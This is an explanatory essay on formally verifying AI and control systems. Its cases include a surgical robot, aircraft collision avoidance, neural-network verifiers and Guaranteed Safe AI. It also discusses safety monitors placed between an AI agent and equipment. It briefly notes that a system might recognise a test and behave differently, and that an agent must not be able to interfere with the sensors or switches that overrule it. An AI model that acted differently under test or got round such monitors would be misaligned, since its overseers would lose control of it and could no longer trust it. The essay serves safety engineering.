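*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property the system must have (Φ). The procedure outputs yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates the property. For the tank, S models the sensor, circuit and valve, E models the inflow and the agent's commands, and Φ is "the level never goes above 10 m".

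Engineers often deliberately include more behaviour in the environment model than could really occur. The tank proof does this by letting the agent command anything. A "yes" therefore holds for the real agent, whose behaviour is only part of what the model allows, but a "no" may be a false alarm. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list everything that matters. If the model lets any pedestrian step in front of the car at any moment, the answer is "no" for every moving car, so engineers learn nothing from it.

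### A surgical robot that could slip past its boundaries

Attempting a proof can reveal a design fault that tests have missed. *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) analysed a robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe volume with flat boundaries, and the robot is supposed to stop the tool from crossing them.

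The robot's developers had tried an earlier control rule on a cadaver. It kept the tool inside the boundaries, but near a boundary it resisted movement in every direction, even away from it. They therefore wrote a new rule for the zone within a distance D of a boundary:

new velocity = old velocity − (1 − d/D) × (the part of the velocity perpendicular to the boundary)

Here d is the tool's distance from the boundary. The robot subtracts none of the perpendicular motion at the edge of the zone and all of it at the boundary. The developers knew that the calculation behaved oddly where boundaries met at an acute angle, but they didn't know whether this mattered in practice.

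Kouskoulas and colleagues described the robot in a logic for systems that combine step-by-step software with continuous motion, and used a program to check every step of their proofs. The property required a tool that starts in a safe place to stay in one, however the surgeon uses the robot. The surgeon therefore has the same role as the agent in the tank proof and can push in any direction at any time.

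They first proved the rule safe for one boundary and a robot that reacts instantly. But the real software could take up to 18.2 milliseconds between decisions. In that time, a tool moving at 10 cm per second travels 1.8 mm and could pass through a narrow slowing zone. The researchers redesigned the rule to predict the tool's path until the next decision. They listed seven ways the tool could move relative to the boundary, worked out how much braking each needed, and proved the new rule safe for one boundary.

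With several boundaries, the proof failed and produced a counterexample. Where a floor and a sloping ceiling meet in a narrow wedge, the robot may push the tool through the floor when it corrects the tool's motion to keep it away from the ceiling. The odd behavior at acute angles was therefore dangerous, and a cadaver test would have revealed the danger only if the surgeon had happened to set up such a wedge and push into it.

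The repaired algorithm slows the whole movement instead of subtracting part of it, because slowing the tool for one boundary can't undo the protection at another. Kouskoulas and colleagues then produced a machine-checked proof that holds for any number of boundaries, so a surgeon can add a fourth without a new proof. The robot had no learned component, and the proof covers the algorithm's design but not the finished software.

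### Collision avoidance from a table

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, looks up its advice in a large table. Its developers used a computer to find the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. Engineers can read any entry in the table, but there is no short rule for them to check.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, got around this by proving something about flight instead of about the table. They worked out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, if the pilot follows it and the other assumptions hold. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose the advice is to climb, the pilot starts climbing after 5 seconds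 at 10 m per second, and the other aircraft flies level. The two will pass each other in T seconds and must then be at least 30 m apart. If h is the pilot's present height above the other aircraft, climbing is safe when

h + 10 × (T − 5) ≥ 30

With 20 seconds left, the pilot can start as much as 120 m below the other aircraft and still climb safely past it. With 7 seconds left, the pilot must already be 10 m above.

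Jeannin and colleagues used a computer to prove their more detailed conditions, then compared them with the advice that a development version of ACAS X actually gave and found some conflicts. These gave the developers specific cases to investigate, though a conflict does not necessarily mean that the aircraft would collide, because the system can change its advice moments later. The proof was about aircraft motion, so it would remain valid if the developers changed the system's table.

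### How a program checks a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be too large for certified aircraft computers. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the encounters tested.

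*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method of checking all the encounters in a given range. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Checking the network is difficult because each ReLU may receive either a positive or a negative number. If engineers knew which ReLUs were receiving positive numbers, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily.

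A network with two ReLUs shows the main techniques. Its input x is between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. One approach is to bound each term separately. Both terms are between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it ignores that both terms can't be large at once. The other approach is to split into cases. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so it never exceeds 1.5.

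Splitting alone would take far too long for ACAS Xu, since 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Verifiers therefore also use bounds to show that many ReLUs can be in only one state, and split only where necessary. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the bounds settled the rest, though one property needed about 37,000 splits per network. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

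The researchers checked ten properties, each on between 1 and 45 networks. Six held on every network checked, including two that forbid a network from reporting "no conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Another held on 41 networks, after nearly 110 hours of computing, but the program timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property that concerned a single network.

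The remaining two properties failed. One failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The other failure was a real error. The network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, as simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues cautioned that their program rounded numbers to save time, so its "yes" answers were not fully guaranteed.

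### What verifiers could do by 2026

Researchers compare such programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The next year there were thirteen programs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A program called α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

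The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three programs solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware.

The winner's results on other problems show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
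| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advice over a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to pixels don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to pixels don't change the label | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
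| Drone controller with a model of the drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The system never leaves a safe set of states | 12 of 12 |

The image classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but it consists mostly of simple operations such as ReLUs. A transformer also multiplies together quantities that depend on the input, so splitting on ReLUs doesn't reduce it to linear equations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the benchmark's designers had removed the transformer problems that a simple method could solve.

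Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. This result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored very well. Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The organizers want every "proved" answer to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check.

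Even a correct proof may cover only part of what a network does. One image classifier, trained to be easier to verify, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. The winning program could prove for only 66% of them that the label was right and would stay the same after tiny changes to the pixels.

Progress may remain fast. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

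### The network and the loop

Most of these problems concern a network's response to a single input. In a plant or an aircraft, each response changes the next input, and a series of individually reasonable responses can still end badly.

Suppose a network corrects a reactor's temperature once a minute, and engineers have proved that it always corrects in the right direction. If each correction is 2.5 times the error, a reactor that is 2 °C too hot will next be 3 °C too cold, then 4.5 °C too hot, 6.75 °C too cold and about 10 °C too hot. The proof is still correct, even though the temperature swings further from its target every minute. Similarly, in Alhazmi's simulated plant, five changes each passed a six-hour check but together drained a vessel.

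ACAS Xu had the same gap, because Katz and colleagues had proved properties of the networks' advice but not that aircraft following it would avoid each other. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They found encounters in which the aircraft collided, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. The networks were early prototypes, not a system in service, but researchers had been using them for years as a standard example of neural-network verification.

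A verifier can check the whole loop by starting with a set of possible states, calculating every state the system could be in one step later, and repeating. However, small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a better network corrects half the error each minute, and the error starts between −1 and 1 °C. The correction is then between −0.5 and 0.5 °C. A crude verifier that ignores the link between the error and the correction would calculate that the next error could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 °C. After ten steps, its estimate would be about ±58 °C, while the true error would be within about ±0.001 °C. Better verifiers track how the quantities depend on one another, but this takes more computing.

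The alternative is to find a set of states that the system can't leave. If every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set, a system that starts there stays there forever. Engineers therefore have to check only a single step from each state in the set. The safety certificates in the table work this way. In the competition, three programs settled all twelve certificate problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

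In the drone problems, which use a related idea, researchers train a function that gives each state a number, somewhat like energy. They then try to prove that this number keeps falling as the drone flies, which would show that the drone settles down. The winner and Vibecheck each proved this for 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples for the other 12. The benchmark's designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, to make the problems manageable.

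The certificate and drone problems involve at most six quantities that change over time, such as positions and speeds. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant has about 50. Dividing each quantity's range into ten parts would give a million combinations for six quantities and 10⁵⁰ for 50. Verifiers can often avoid checking most of the combinations, but a proof about a learned controller for a whole chemical plant is still far beyond what they have achieved in these competitions.

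Engineers can therefore feasibly verify a small learned controller with a few inputs if they can write down the physics of its control loop and the property to be proved is a simple inequality. The controller at Yokkaichi, which moves two valves, might be a reasonable candidate if someone had a good enough model of the column.

### Why a language-model agent has no full specification

For a language-model agent, all three of the inputs that Seshia and colleagues describe are a problem.

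The model itself is a very large transformer, and even tiny transformers are hard to verify. Researchers have begun to apply verifiers to language models, but as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, verifiers that can handle large networks are usually incomplete: their "yes" answers are reliable in principle, but they may give no answer. A language model also writes one piece of a word at a time and reads what it has written before continuing, so even a single reply is a loop of many steps.

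The environment includes anything that people or other software might write to the agent. A verifier can handle the infinitely many temperatures between 80 and 90 °C together because they form a simple range. But no comparable range contains every sentence that means "the vessel is too hot" and excludes those that mean the opposite.

A benchmark in the 2026 competition tested verifiers on a small network that sorts sentences, such as questions to a medical chatbot, into categories. The benchmark included rewordings of each sentence with the same meaning. It used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, then drew a box around the numbers for each sentence. The verifiers had to prove that the small network put everything in the box in the right category. Two programs settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small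 network, not the language model that produced the numbers, and another rewording could fall outside the box.

The hardest part is stating the property to be proved. Engineers could easily specify that the supervisor in Alhazmi's plant must keep a temperature target between 70 and 85 °C. But they also want it to respond sensibly to faults nobody foresaw and to give operators an accurate account of what is happening. Nobody has a formula for "sensibly", or for whether an English sentence accurately describes a plant. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, notes that formal verification often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning. The participants also agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another, so a list of forbidden actions would not be enough.

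An AI tool has already helped to build one of the best verifiers, and better programs could find longer proofs about larger networks. They could also suggest specifications, but people would still have to decide whether a specification captured what they wanted, and people don't fully know what they want from open-ended work. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to specify a learned component whose task resembles the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

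They advise specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned part. For example, a self-driving car should keep a minimum distance from other objects, however its vision network classifies them. The tank proof takes the same approach, so it would hold even for a language model that nobody can specify. But it covers only overflow, so an agent that left the tank empty or sent the liquid to the wrong tank would still meet the specification.

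## Where a proof stops: assumptions, specifications and the real world

In the storage tank proof, a simple circuit closes the inlet valve whenever the level sensor reads 9.3 m or more, which keeps the level at or below 10 m whatever the agent does. The proof is correct, but the tank could still hurt someone, because the specification may omit something that matters, the model of the environment may be wrong, or the machine in the plant may differ from the one in the proof.

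### Three ways to break the tank proof

Suppose a reactor drains into the tank. The reactor overheats and operators need to empty it quickly, but the tank is nearly full, so the circuit shuts the inlet. The hot liquid can't drain, and the reactor bursts. The system still met its specification, because the level in the tank never passed 10 m and the designers had written no rule about the reactor.

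The environment model can also fail in a simpler way. The proof assumes that the valve shuts within 30 seconds, but a valve that nobody has moved for months can stick. If the valve jams fully open when the true level is 9.4 m, the level keeps rising at up to 0.02 m per second and can reach the top in 30 seconds. Boeing made a similar mistake on the 737 MAX. It assumed that the pilots, who were part of the environment, would respond within three seconds, but they took longer.

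Finally, suppose the circuit is a small computer that stores its limit in centimetres, as the binary number 1110100010, or 930. A stray particle flips the digit worth 64 from 0 to 1:

930 + 64 = 994 cm

highest possible level = 9.94 + 0.1 + (0.02 × 30) = 10.64 m

The program is still the one in the proof, but the computer is now working with a different number.

Each gap needs a different repair. Maintenance staff can test the valve. The designers can store three copies of the limit, have the computer use the value that at least two of them share, and extend the proof to cover any single corrupted copy. The computer would still use a wrong limit if two copies were corrupted in the same way. Someone who knew the plant had to think of the reactor, because no calculation about the tank would have included it.

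### Smith's argument about models

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a general version of the problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). His main example was a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning system in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not thought about. Smith's argument runs roughly as follows:

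1. A computer deals with the world through a model, which its designers chose.
2. Every model leaves things out. One that left out nothing would be as complicated as the world.
3. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both depend on the model.
4. No such proof compares the model with the world.
5. The computer's actions nevertheless affect the whole world, including the parts the model leaves out.

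A program proved correct can still do the wrong thing. Smith thought "relative consistency" would be a more accurate name for what these proofs establish.

The premises are hard to deny, but they don't make all models equally doubtful. Leaving something out of a model is different from assuming that it won't happen. The tank model leaves out rain, confused operators and the agent's motives, but the proof still covers them as long as the level rises no faster than 0.02 m per second and the other assumptions hold. The radar's designers couldn't use a limit like this to cover what they left out, because they had to distinguish missiles from everything else that reflects radio waves.

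The fourth premise of Smith's argument also allows evidence other than proof. For example, an engineer can measure how fast the tank fills with every pump running. Confidence in the finished system therefore comes partly from measurement and experience, and can't be stronger than they are.

### Fetzer's argument about machines

Three years later another philosopher, James Fetzer, directed a related argument at the computer itself. Fetzer's *Program Verification* (1988) can be put in three premises:

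1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, whose properties follow from definitions.
2. An algorithm is abstract, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process.
3. People can learn what a physical process will do only from observation, which may mislead them.

Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable, general method of guaranteeing what programs do "is not even a theoretical possibility".

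Fetzer's article caused an uproar. Ten researchers denied that it was a serious scientific analysis in the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They objected that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal and that they had never sought an absolute guarantee. People had been proving properties of programs for decades. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) dated Alan Turing's proof of a small program to 1948.

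Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gave a much shorter reply to the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, such as "the valve is open or it is not", then every program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This refutes the claim in its most sweeping form, but it is of little use to a plant's owner, whose specification has to rule out some behavior.

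The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Calculating the load a bridge can carry is also applied mathematics, and the answer depends on the steel being as strong as assumed. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had made the same reservation when he wrote that proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware would allow "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics" (quoted in Rapaport's reading list *Can Programs Be Verified?*, 2012).

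### The Airbus A320 recall

The reliability of the electronics became a practical problem for about 6,000 airliners in November 2025. On October 30, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital.

On November 28, Airbus said its analysis of a recent incident had shown that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day but was more cautious about the cause, citing a preliminary Airbus assessment that a malfunction in one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers may have contributed. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to fix the computers before the aircraft carried passengers again.

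These statements established that the aircraft had a vulnerability serious enough to ground a fleet, but not that solar radiation caused the October incident. A corrupted bit usually leaves no physical trace. Some radiation specialists suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system, because the sun had been fairly quiet that day.

The episode supports Fetzer's point that a program's text doesn't determine what the machine will do. Neither announcement mentioned a proof, so the episode doesn't show that one failed. But the repair is evidence that analysis can cover hardware faults. Airlines repaired most of the aircraft by reinstalling an earlier version of the software, which suggests that the two versions differed in how well they handled corrupted data. Both versions could have been proved correct on the assumption of perfect memory, but a proof that allowed for corrupted values might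 have revealed the difference.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed to bring more of this uncertainty into the mathematics. Stuart Russell, Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, who had all worked on verification, co-wrote it. The paper argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because the conditions of use will drift from the test conditions, and because a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

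The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects and how much risk are acceptable, and ideally reflects a public decision. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

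This resembles the three-part procedure that Seshia described in 2017, but the result no longer has to be yes or no. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. If that can't be proved either, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of the upper limit that becomes reliable with more computing time.

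The sticking valve shows how the middle option works. Suppose the circuit has to close the valve ten times a year, and the valve sticks somewhere between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 closings. Nobody knows where in that range the true figure lies, or has good reason to favour one part of it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. A cautious verifier uses the worst value:

chance of an overflow in a year ≤ 10 × (1/1,000) = 1%

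The bound holds even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. But it covers only overflows caused by a sticking valve, and the owner still has to trust the range.

### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that advocates of this approach were promising far more than it could deliver. His main point, close to Smith's, was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had used formal verification to check part of its computer system for design errors but had proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

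Dickson also thought that the threats people worry about most would be the hardest to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus, someone would have to predict what any given sequence does inside a human body. By 2022, researchers had managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a perfect model, they would lack the measurements of the body needed to start a simulation. Dickson expected any help from AI to come too late. If someone did produce a proof about a machine, its buyer would have no easy way to know that their machine matched the one described in the proof.

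Hatfield-Dodds made a similar complaint about the biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but did not accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

The replies partly narrowed the claim. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who did not co-write the proposal, pointed out that its 17 authors had not promised a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow for a small probability of harm. Dickson had drawn his strongest quotations from an earlier paper by two of those authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which did describe AI that provably could not do certain things.

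Omohundro answered that experts would list the permitted DNA sequences and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others, so nobody would have to predict the effects of every sequence. He added that engineers can design a machine that is easy to verify instead of trying to verify one they already have. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise defended a specific use of formal methods rather than every use people might imagine.

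Omohundro's version is much more plausible, but it works by relying on experts to judge the biology when they decide what goes on the list, rather than covering it in the proof. If the experts permit a harmful sequence, the machine can make it and still meet its specification. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff, since a committee can take its time examining a list.

How strongly Dickson's objections apply depends on the equipment an industrial agent might control. A tank is far easier to model than a human body, and its owner can measure its initial level. It might be easy to prove that an infusion pump stays within its flow limit, but proving that the dose is safe for every patient would still require modeling human biology. For both the tank and the pump, his question remains whether the real machine matches the one in the proof.

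### What became of Safeguarded AI

In 2024 the British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme first led by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's output through only if it came with adequate evidence of safety.

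ARIA has since cut back much of the programme's work on physical equipment. It first cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. He therefore considered a dedicated team much less valuable than when the programme began, and thought ARIA would probably select none of the applicants.

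ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, but let the first-round projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme turned to cybersecurity because the need there was most urgent. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann's updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

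Most of the work described in ARIA's *Funded projects* is theoretical. The first group of teams is developing a common language for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates, and intends to produce a dissertation-length definition of it. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains work. In its latest funding call, ARIA asks for security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then attack the software.

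Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for early results, because an American defence programme has already shown that software with verified components could withstand sustained attacks, including aboard a crewed helicopter. But the change of direction leaves the original question about physical equipment largely open. ARIA gave urgency as its reason and did not report that the physical modelling had failed, so the change is only weak evidence for Dickson's view. Ammann still lists industrial process control and medical-device controllers among possible applications. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

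### Does incompleteness rule out safety proofs?

A more radical objection is that the guarantees people want are mathematically impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats each case of an AI system's behaviour as a string x that records the input, the output and the policy the output should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a million zeros have much lower complexity than a million random digits.

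Hasan's theorem concerns any fixed, sound system of proof. Once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of this form:

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n

To see why, suppose it could do so for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search through all the proofs in order, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and print its x. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write when n is a million. This short program would therefore print a string that supposedly has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

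Hasan's proof is valid, but it does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. It shows only that a verifier cannot prove a case to be both compliant and highly complex, and a plant's owner needs proof only of compliance.

For example, a log might contain 1,000 random level readings between 0.00 and 9.99 m, each followed by a command to the valve. The readings alone contain about 10,000 bits of information, so the log is almost certainly complex. Yet a simple program can prove that this log, or one of any length, complies with the rule "close the valve at 9.3 m or above" by checking one line at a time. The program may be unable to prove that the log has no shorter description, but running the tank doesn't require that proof.

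Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each decision. This could be useful, but if his conclusion were right, the approach would fail for the same complex cases, because those proofs also have to belong to some fixed system.

Turing's and Gödel's results imply that no verifier can settle every safety question about every possible program. This limit matters to someone who has to approve arbitrary software, but an engineer who can choose a simpler design can avoid programs whose safety is too hard to prove. The tank's designers did this by placing a circuit they understood between the valve and the agent, which they did not understand.

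### What the tank proof is worth

As AI tools do more of the work of finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to examine. The tank's specs and assumptions fit in a short table.

| Condition | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The level rises by at most 0.02 m per second | Measure the inflow with every pump at full power |
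| The valve shuts within 30 seconds | Close it every month and time it |
| The sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 m | Compare it with an independent gauge |
| The agent can't interfere with the sensor, circuit or valve | Inspect the connections and hire someone to try |
| The circuit runs the program in the proof, with the right limit | Compare the installed copy with the verified one and check the memory for errors |
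| Keeping the level below 10 m causes no harm elsewhere | Review the whole plant with the people who run it |

The proof saves the owner from having to search all the sequences of commands the agent might send for one that could make the tank overflow. The owner can instead check the first five conditions by ordinary engineering. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a type of valve sticks less than once in 1,000 closings, engineers need about 3,000 closings without a failure, which they could collect from many similar valves. Checking the last condition still requires an open-ended search, which the proof does not shorten.

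None of the conditions depends on how the agent works, so the proof still applies after a supplier retrains or replaces the agent, provided the new one can't reach anything the old one couldn't.

The conditions do have to stay true, as those behind the safety review at Texas City did not.

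## Placing a verified safety monitor between the agent and the equipment

The tank's overflow proof held for any agent because a simple circuit could overrule the agent. Engineers use the same approach for much more complicated equipment. They leave the agent unproved and add a safety monitor, a simple component that checks the agent's commands or their effects and blocks or replaces unsafe commands. The monitor can be small enough to prove correct. The Therac-20 had protective circuits of this kind, which the Therac-25 lacked. Safety standards for process plants also favour keeping protection separate from control.

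### Stopping the process

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only job is to bring a plant to a safe state. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a plant with eleven such safety functions. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone, and its reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. Its protection against high pressure works as follows:

1. The safety logic reads the reactor's true pressure, separately from the possibly faulty reading that the ordinary controllers use.
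2. At 4.00 bar it shuts off the heating and orders two gas outlets to open fully. These orders override anything the controllers or the agent request.
3. The orders stay in force until the pressure falls below 3.80 bar and someone requests a reset. The gap between 4.00 and 3.80 keeps the system from switching on and off repeatedly.
4. If the pressure reaches 4.35 bar instead, another function cuts the feed to 40% and stops the plant.

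The agent can't change these thresholds or switch the functions off. But even correct logic depends on working equipment. One simulated fault keeps a gas outlet from opening more than 20%, and an order to open it fully does not clear the fault.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Shutting equipment down halts production in a plant and isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, keeps the equipment running. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. The complex controller runs the equipment until the switch detects that the equipment is close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The simple controller then takes over.

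Suppose a learned controller heats a reactor that must never exceed 100 °C. It can raise the temperature by at most 0.1 °C per second, and the switch checks a sensor every 10 seconds. The sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 °C. When the simple controller takes over, it shuts off the steam, but heat already in the jacket can warm the vessel by another 4 °C. The switch therefore has to act at

100 − 4 − (0.1 × 10) − 0.5 = 94.5 °C

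Engineers need a simple controller that can do the job, even if less well than the learned one. They need to prove that it can always recover from the state in which it takes over, and that the learned controller can't interfere with the switch. They don't need to prove anything about the learned controller's neural network.

### Changing only the unsafe commands

A command filter leaves the agent in control and alters a command only as much as safety requires. In general form, it picks

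the command closest to the agent's, among those that keep the system safe

For the infusion pump that must never deliver more than 10 ml in any 60 minutes, the calculation is short:

dose delivered = the smaller of (the agent's request) and (10 ml − volume delivered in the last 60 minutes)

The pump may deliver at most 10 ml in any hour. If it has delivered 8 ml in the past hour and the agent requests 1 ml, the patient gets 1 ml. If the agent requests 3 ml, the monitor reduces the dose to 2 ml. No dose can take the hourly total above 10 ml, and the total can only fall between doses, so the limit always holds.

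Equipment that moves is harder to monitor, because a command that looks safe now may leave too little room to stop later. Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed a surgical robot with a safety filter of this kind, and they had to make the filter predict the tool's path until its next decision.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for such monitors comes from the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they black out, lose their sense of direction or concentrate too hard on a target. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

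The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service in late 2014. According to the *Auto GCAS* page from Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation shows why the system needs to predict the path instead of enforcing a minimum altitude. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 metres per second, takes one second to roll level, and then pulls up along a circle with a radius of 1,000 m:

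height needed = 200 × sin(dive angle) + 1,000 × (1 − cos(dive angle))

Recovering from a 30° dive takes about 234 m of height, and recovering from a 60° dive takes about 673 m. A fixed limit of 234 m would be far too low for the steeper dive, while a limit of 673 m would interrupt ordinary low flying. Under the requirements quoted by Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when it has to.

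Testers flew 141 hours and carried out about 1,600 automatic recoveries before Auto GCAS entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots was a student who had lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes his later meeting with the squadron that had tested the system. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said it had saved at least that many pilots and aircraft when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to fit it to two aircraft types, Aviation Week reports.

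These rescues are strong evidence that the system works and is worth having, but they don't give its failure rate, because the count leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 successes would show only that it fails less than about 22% of the time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The flight tests could support a figure that high. If all 1,600 recoveries succeeded, the failure rate under test conditions was probably below 1 in 530.

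The system also protects against mistakes by human pilots. Its calculation uses the aircraft's path and the terrain, so it would apply in the same way to an aircraft flown by software, even if an AI agent made different mistakes.

### Language models that propose, and checks that decide

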